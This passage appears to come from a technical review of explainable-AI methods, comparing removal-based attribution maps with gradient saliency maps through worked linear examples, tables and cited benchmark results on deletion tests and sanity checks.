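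*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common attribution methods give in a similar two-feature problem. When the noise in the features was correlated, the suppressor got a nonzero Shapley value with both marginal and conditional sampling. For a linear unit, the marginal Shapley value equals the score for removing the feature alone, so the marginal result applies directly to prediction difference analysis. The suppressor also scored high on a simple form of the deletion test, because removing it makes the predictions worse. A deletion test would therefore count a high attribution score for a suppressor as correct.

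Ranking the features by the size of their scores does not solve the problem. In another example by Haufe and colleagues (2013), the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The problem could also affect the brain scan maps of Zintgraf and colleagues, who used a linear classifier. They cite Haufe's work to note that interpreting such a classifier's weights can be misleading. But by the formula for linear units, their scores are roughly these weights multiplied by the difference between each voxel's value and its replacement. A blue region in an HIV patient's scan could mark tissue that the disease does not affect, which the classifier uses only to correct for variation between people. The classifier was 69.3 per cent accurate, and Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for the maps.

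Haufe and colleagues (2024) propose that a feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. They mention lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in photographs. This standard makes sense for a doctor looking for diseased tissue, but it is too strict for someone who wants to know what the network computes, because overwriting x₂ changes the output, and a network that depends on the wall may fail when the wall is repainted.

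For linear models, Haufe and colleagues (2013) address this problem by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the whole data set. In the example above, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. But these scores describe the data set and are the same for every image.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the idea to single images. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. It then measures how strongly each feature varies with that linear model's output among similar training images. They tested it on artificial images of block shapes against smoothed noise, where background pixels help the network remove the noise from the shapes. PatternLocal attributed less importance to irrelevant pixels than the other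 attribution methods did. But when the shapes could move and rotate, it did no better than simple edge filters that don't use the network, and sometimes did worse. It also requires images aligned with one another, which Gjølbye and colleagues expect to be a problem for natural photographs.

The watermark experiment gives some indication of how much suppressors distort maps of real photographs, which is hard to estimate. Clark and colleagues also trained networks on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so it carried no information but could hide parts of the animal. The weight these networks' maps gave the watermark differed little from the weight it got in maps of networks trained without any watermark. If suppression were a major influence, it should have been clearly greater. Whether the test photograph contained a watermark explained over 45 per cent of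 the variation in the watermarked area's share of the scores, while how the network was trained explained at most 3 per cent. However, all five methods tested use gradients or pass scores backwards through the network, and Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores before comparing the maps.

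## Comparison with gradient-based saliency maps

All five methods in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment work backwards through the network, which is much faster than removing patches one by one. The simplest backward method computes the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel. Prediction difference analysis is usually compared with this method, and the two can produce very different maps.

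### The derivative of a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of each weight then measures how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ its score S behaves almost as if it were:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

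The *gradient saliency map* shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map shows the largest absolute value. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives, as it does in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The score S is the logit. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

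They interpreted a large value as meaning that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they entered a localisation contest on ImageNet. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5 per cent of each map and the background's from the bottom 30 per cent, then gave these colours to a segmentation program, which outlined the object. The error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on bounding boxes. This is a good result for a network trained only on image labels. But the segmentation program extended the object from its most distinctive parts to the rest, so the error rate does not measure how much of the object the raw maps covered.

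### Why the map drops the sign

The sign of a derivative means something different from the sign of a removal score. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the class's score, not that the pixel's present value supports the class. For example, the black nose of a white dog may well have a negative derivative for "dog", because a brighter nose would look less like a nose. Yet the nose is evidence for the dog because it is dark. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that the sign of a derivative can't be read as evidence for or against the class, so they show absolute values when they compare gradient maps with their own.

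Taking absolute values removes a misleading sign, but the resulting map still doesn't show whether a region it marks as important, such as the nose, is evidence for or against "dog".

Several refinements try to recover this information or to reduce noise:

- *Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and brightens it step by step until it becomes the photograph. The method averages each pixel's derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.
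- *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their gradient maps.

SmoothGrad is closely related to perturbation-based methods. If its noise is normally distributed and independent for each pixel, the average derivative equals the slope that a linear regression would find between a pixel's noise and the network's output. One could therefore estimate the same map without derivatives, by perturbing the image and recording the outputs, as LIME does. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), SmoothGrad needed fewer noisy copies to reach stable scores than a variant of LIME for this kind of noise, on data sets from fields such as finance and online shopping. SmoothGrad's perturbation is still unnatural, since independent noise on every pixel covers the photograph with static.

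### One formula for a linear unit

The methods are easiest to compare on a unit that is a weighted sum of pixels,

f(x) = b + Σ wⱼ xⱼ

The derivative with respect to pixel i is wᵢ, whatever the image shows. Removing pixel i leaves every other term of the sum unchanged, which gives the earlier formula for the activation difference,

wᵢ (xᵢ − average replacement)

With marginal sampling, a pixel's average replacement is its mean over the data set. With conditional sampling, it is the pixel's expected value given the other pixels. Similarly, gradient times input corresponds to replacing the pixel with 0, and integrated gradients corresponds to replacing it with its value in the baseline image.

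In the table, pixel A has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.8. Its mean over the data set is 0.5, and the value predicted from its neighbours is 0.75. Pixel B has a weight of −2 and a value of 0.1, with a mean of 0.5 and a predicted value of 0.2.

| Method | Score for a linear unit | Pixel A | Pixel B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | wᵢ | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient saliency map | absolute value of wᵢ | 2 | 2 |
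| Gradient times input | wᵢ xᵢ | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients from black | wᵢ (xᵢ − 0) | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Removal, marginal sampling | wᵢ (xᵢ − mean) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Removal, conditional sampling | wᵢ (xᵢ − predicted value) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Pixel B behaves like the dog's nose. It is darker than usual and has a negative weight, so its darkness raises the unit's value and both removal scores are positive. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives a negative score, because this compares the pixel with black, and dark grey is brighter than black. For the same reason, a completely black pixel always scores 0 with gradient times input, and with integrated gradients from a black baseline, however much its darkness matters.

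The weight also doesn't reflect how much a pixel varies. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. Both samplers replace black with black, so its removal score is 0. Its derivative is the weight on that pixel, which training never adjusted because the pixel was always 0. Unless the training procedure shrinks unused weights, the gradient map shows the weight's random initial value. The derivative correctly measures how sensitive the output is to a white dot in the corner, but such a dot never appears in the data.

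### Slopes and steps

The gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, while removal usually makes a large one, and a nonlinear unit can respond differently to the two. Take a unit that computes min(x, 1), with x = 2 and a replacement value of 0. A small change to x leaves the output at 1, so the derivative is 0, and so is gradient times input. Removal lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it gives x a score of 1.

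Integrated gradients gives the correct score of 1 here. The derivative is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its average is ½, which is multiplied by the total change in x of 2. SmoothGrad recovers only part of the effect. With noise of standard deviation 1, about 16 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so the score is about 0.16.

Conversely, a gradient can exaggerate a small effect. A unit that computes x + 0.1 sin(100x) adds a fine ripple to a straight line. Its derivative swings between −9 and 11 as x changes by a few hundredths, although the ripple never shifts the output by more than 0.1 in either direction. A gradient map of a network with many such ripples would look like noise, while the ripples would hardly affect removal scores. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 averages the ripple away and returns a score of almost exactly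 1.

Sometimes, however, a gradient-based method is a better guide to a large change than removal. Suppose a unit computes min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both pixels are 1. As in the "1 OR 1" example, both removal scores are 0, and so are both derivatives. Integrated gradients starts from two black pixels and brightens both together. The output rises during the first half of the path and then stays at 1, so each pixel scores ½, which is also its Shapley value. Integrated gradients can therefore detect redundant evidence that removing one patch at a time misses. But it runs the network on darkened copies of the photograph, which are also off-distribution.

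### Objects and outlines

In the 2016 version of their paper, Zintgraf and colleagues compared gradient-based and perturbation-based maps on AlexNet by marking the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest absolute scores. They computed both maps for the logit of the highest-scoring class. For the perturbation-based map, they removed one pixel at a time, conditioning on the surrounding 5 by 5 square. The gradient's top pixels lay mainly on the object, while the removal method marked its outlines.

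The outlines may come mostly from the sampler, which predicts pixels badly at edges. If AlexNet responds almost linearly to a change in a single pixel, the removal score is roughly the derivative multiplied by the difference between the pixel's actual and predicted values. One could test this explanation with a single backward pass, by multiplying the gradient map by that difference at each pixel and seeing whether the outlines appear.

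For 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, including some that the classifier got wrong, the 2017 paper shows the gradient map and the removal map for the correct class. Random selection is an improvement on hand-picked examples. But Zintgraf and colleagues neither score the maps nor count how often one was better, so readers have to compare them by eye.

The maps also differ in smoothing and colouring as well as in method. The removal maps average the scores of overlapping windows, which smooths the result, and show positive and negative scores in different colours. The gradient maps show one unsmoothed absolute value per pixel. A reader may prefer the removal maps because they are smoother, and a fairer comparison would have averaged the derivatives over the same windows. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image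 Explanations* (2024) reports that segmentation and smoothing influenced quality more than the choice among removal methods did.

In the 2016 comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues observed that the gradient map often highlights the object, whereas their own map can also mark the context. But the pictures don't show which parts of the context AlexNet used.

### The brain scans

The brain-scan study offers a cleaner comparison because the classifier was linear. Zintgraf and colleagues had scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people. Each voxel's value measured how strongly water diffuses in one preferred direction, which tends to decrease where tissue has microscopic damage. They trained a logistic regression classifier on twelve slices of the brain, using scans of 70 patients and all 70 healthy people. Its accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation was 69.3 per cent, compared with about 50 per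 cent for guessing.

The log odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the voxels, so the gradient of the log odds is the list of weights. Neuroscientists often plot these weights as a map, and the study used this map as its baseline. The weight map looked noisier than the removal map, with the important voxels scattered more widely. It was also the same for every person, while the removal map differed from scan to scan.

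Both differences follow almost entirely from the arithmetic. The removal score of a window is approximately the sum of weight × (value − predicted value) over its voxels. A window of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels sums 27 such terms, and each voxel's final score is the average over the 27 windows that contain it. The result is a weighted average over a block of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels, so it would look smoother than the raw weights even if the weights were pure noise. The formula also includes the person's voxel values, so the map has to differ between people.

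The removal score's dependence on the person's values is still useful. If damage lowers a voxel's value, its weight for "HIV" should be negative, and the weight map shows the same negative weight for everyone. A patient whose value is lower than expected from the surrounding tissue gets a positive removal score, which correctly marks the voxel as one of the reasons for the classification. A person with an unusually high value gets a negative score.

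Zintgraf and colleagues judged these maps by eye too, without a systematic assessment by medical experts.

### The price of a map

A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the map takes about as much as three forward passes. The sliding window with ten samples needs 462,250 forward passes, or about 150,000 times as much computation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad lie in between, since they repeat the gradient calculation for each step of the path or each noisy copy. Fifty repetitions take about as much computation as 150 forward passes.

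Removal methods need more network runs than gradient methods mostly because of the number of patches. With 25 superpixels and ten samples each, removal takes 250 runs, about as many as integrated gradients, but the map then has only 25 distinct scores.

Gradient methods are faster, but they require access to the network's weights, whereas removal needs only its outputs. Gu and Tresp could therefore apply their contextual method to commercial image-recognition services from Google, IBM and Microsoft, which return predictions but keep their networks private.

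### Removing the strongest patch

Gu and Tresp also ran a numerical comparison. For 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs classified by VGG16, they located the highest score in each map, covered that spot with a patch of 9 by 9 pixels in a constant mean colour and measured the change in the log odds:

log [ odds before / odds after ]

A larger value means that the map's highest score marked a spot that mattered more. Their contextual method, which scores a patch by giving the network that patch alone, beat both LIME and prediction difference analysis. They claim only that it performs comparably to the gradient methods.

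The test uses only one location per map, so it does not assess the other scores. It may also penalise unsmoothed gradient maps, in which the highest pixel can easily be an outlier. When the network is saturated, perturbing a patch of this size often has little effect on the output.

The test's greatest weakness is that the winner is known in advance. Suppose someone slides the same patch of 9 by 9 pixels in the same colour across the photograph and scores each position by the fall in log odds. The highest score is, by definition, at the position with the largest fall in the test, so no other method could beat this form of Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. Prediction difference analysis is closely related to this method. If it lost, the reason must lie in their few differences: the filling, the slightly different window, the averaging over overlapping windows and the sampling noise.

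### Every deletion test has a filling

The same circularity affects deletion tests that remove pixels until nothing is left. Blücher and colleagues measured it in 2024 by computing Shapley values with several fillings and testing each set of maps with each filling. They removed the superpixels twice, once starting with the highest scores and once starting with the lowest. Their *symmetric relevance gain*, the area between the two curves of class probability, is 0 on average for random scores and larger for better maps.

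Extending the surrounding pixels into a gap is a simple kind of conditional sampling, and filling the gap with patches from training images is marginal sampling. When the deletion test filled gaps by extension, the maps made by extension scored 0.47 and those made with training patches scored about 0.05 less. When the test used training patches instead, the maps made with training patches scored highest and those made by extension scored lowest, about 0.07 less. A deletion test like this can't show which kind of sampling produces better maps, because the ranking can depend on how the test itself fills the gaps.

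Gradient methods don't fill in pixels, but their ranking still depends on the filling used to test them. Blücher and colleagues ranked several gradient and backward-pass methods on 100 random ImageNet photographs under 40 conditions, combining five fillings, four numbers of superpixels and two networks. Removing the highest-scoring superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the lowest-scoring first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first when patches from training images filled the gaps and last when a diffusion model did. With the fillings that disturbed the network most, random scores did better than established methods. Someone could therefore promote a particular method by choosing conditions that favor it.

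The pattern of removed pixels matters as well as the colour that replaces them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares six methods on a pixel-removal test, using either zeros or random noise as the filling and a random order of removal for reference. It attributes the fall in the network's output to both the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels. A gradient map with scattered high scores leads the test to make thousands of tiny holes in the photograph, whereas a smooth map leads it to remove one compact region. If the output falls faster with the scattered map, the holes may be the cause rather than the quality of the map.

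Gradients can also do well in deletion tests because they identify the pixels to which the network is most sensitive. Changing those pixels can create an *adversarial example*, an image with small alterations that make a network fail without removing much of the object. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek and colleagues ran a deletion test on VGG16 and ResNet-50, filling the gaps with a simple inpainting program. Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest fall at first, but its curve then levelled off. Occlusion did not produce such adversarial examples, and neither did *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Counting only the first few per cent of the pixels would have misleadingly favoured integrated gradients.

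### Removal against gradients in 2024

Using both directions of removal makes the test more stable. With the symmetric relevance gain, the 40 conditions produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Blücher and colleagues then compared removal-based methods with gradient methods on ResNet-50. They divided each photograph into 25 superpixels and averaged the gradient methods' pixel scores within each one.

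The table gives the results of two tests. The symmetric test filled the gaps by extending the surrounding pixels. The other test removed pixels only in order from highest score to lowest, filled the gaps with a diffusion model, and measured the improvement over a random order. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Symmetric test | Diffusion test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.22 |
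| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Prediction difference analysis | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient saliency averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Each superpixel shown alone | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Blücher and colleagues conclude that removal methods are significantly more faithful to the network than methods that score single pixels. This holds for Shapley values on the symmetric test, where they scored 0.40 even with the worst filling, but not for all removal methods. Prediction difference analysis did slightly worse than layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs only one backward pass, and showing each superpixel alone did no better than the plain gradient.

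The lead of prediction difference analysis over the noise-averaged gradient is also doubtful. In the symmetric test, prediction difference analysis used the same filling as the test, an advantage the gradient could not have. Shapley values scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower without this advantage. If prediction difference analysis lost as much, it would score 0.26 to 0.28, below the noise-averaged gradient's 0.30. In the diffusion test, where its filling differed from the test's, the two methods tied.

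The poor result of integrated gradients surprised Blücher and colleagues, because this method satisfies several mathematical requirements that the plain gradient does not. They tried only the standard baseline of zeros, so another baseline might do better. Gradient times input probably scored poorly partly because positive and negative values cancelled within the superpixels. Its score rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when they averaged absolute values instead of signed ones. The same change raised the score of integrated gradients by only 0.01.

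These figures do not transfer directly to the sliding window. With 25 superpixels, each covers about 2,000 pixels, twenty times the area of a 10 by 10 window. Removing so much at once makes it less likely that the rest of the image can compensate for the loss, which should help prediction difference analysis.

The results also come from two networks of the same type. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues address the lack of consistent settings with Meta-Rank, a larger platform that tests eight attribution methods with six network architectures and four data sets.

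### Retraining the network for the test

Another way to handle unnatural fillings is to train a network on images that contain them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The user removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with the filling, a loss of accuracy should reflect missing information.

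The test then evaluates the new network rather than the one that produced the maps. The same objection applies to removing features by retraining. A new network may learn to use evidence that the old one did not use. Suppose two patches each identify the class and the old network used only the first. If the map is correct, the test removes the first patch, but the new network learns to use the second, so the accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every attribution method and every proportion of removed pixels requires a separate training run.

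The shapes of the holes can also carry information. If a map outlines birds perfectly, the test cuts bird-shaped holes in the photographs, and a retrained network can learn to recognise a bird by the shape of the hole. Rong and colleagues analysed this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), after noting that different tests gave conflicting rankings of attribution methods. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the holes from neighbouring pixels to make their shapes harder to detect, and needs no retraining. This removes two sources of error, but the test again depends on a particular conditional filling and may favour maps made with a similar one.

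The localisation test does not require filling in removed pixels, but it depends on the assumption that the network uses the object. If gradient maps tend to mark the object while removal maps also mark the context, the gradient maps will score better, even for a network that relies on the context.

### Maps of an untrained network

A more basic test is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compare the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it can't be much use for finding faults in the trained network. In a second check, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

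*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, produced maps that were largely independent of both the weights and the training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals in the backward pass at every layer that sets negative activations to zero. Its maps are crisp and look convincing, so their weak dependence on the weights and training data is a good reason not to judge maps by eye.

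The plain gradient of a linear unit passes the randomisation test easily because its map consists only of the weights. In the linear formula for removal, the score is the weight multiplied by the gap between the pixel's actual and predicted values, and randomisation changes only the weight. With random weights of similar size, the absolute scores would still be largest where the photograph differs most from the sampler's prediction. A single-pixel removal map of an untrained AlexNet might therefore show much the same outlines as a map of the trained network. Zintgraf and colleagues published their maps before anyone had proposed the test, but running it would show how much of the outlines comes from the sampler.

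The result of the sanity check for guided backpropagation also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the check on tasks designed so that each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit, another the shape, and a third has random weights. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of the random network. The paper concludes that the check gives no reason to prefer either method. In an ordinary photograph with a single object in the middle, a map can resemble the object simply because most of the edges are there, so a trained and a random network may produce similar maps.

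Passing the check is weak evidence in a method's favor. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would pass, because the noise would change with the weights.

### Images with a known answer

Designed tasks are useful because the experimenter knows which part of the image determines the label. More recent studies also use them, but do not yet directly compare removal methods with gradient methods. The watermark experiment included no removal method. PatternLocal, which did best on Gjølbye and colleagues' artificial images, also uses statistics from the training data, so its success can't be credited to perturbation alone.

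A known label rule also doesn't determine how the network uses the other pixels. In the earlier lamp example, a benchmark would normally count the wall's pixels as irrelevant because they carry no information about the signal. The gradient saliency map gives the wall and the object the same score of 1 under any lighting, and removal gives the wall a nonzero score with either sampler. The benchmark would mark all these wall scores as errors, even though the unit uses the wall.
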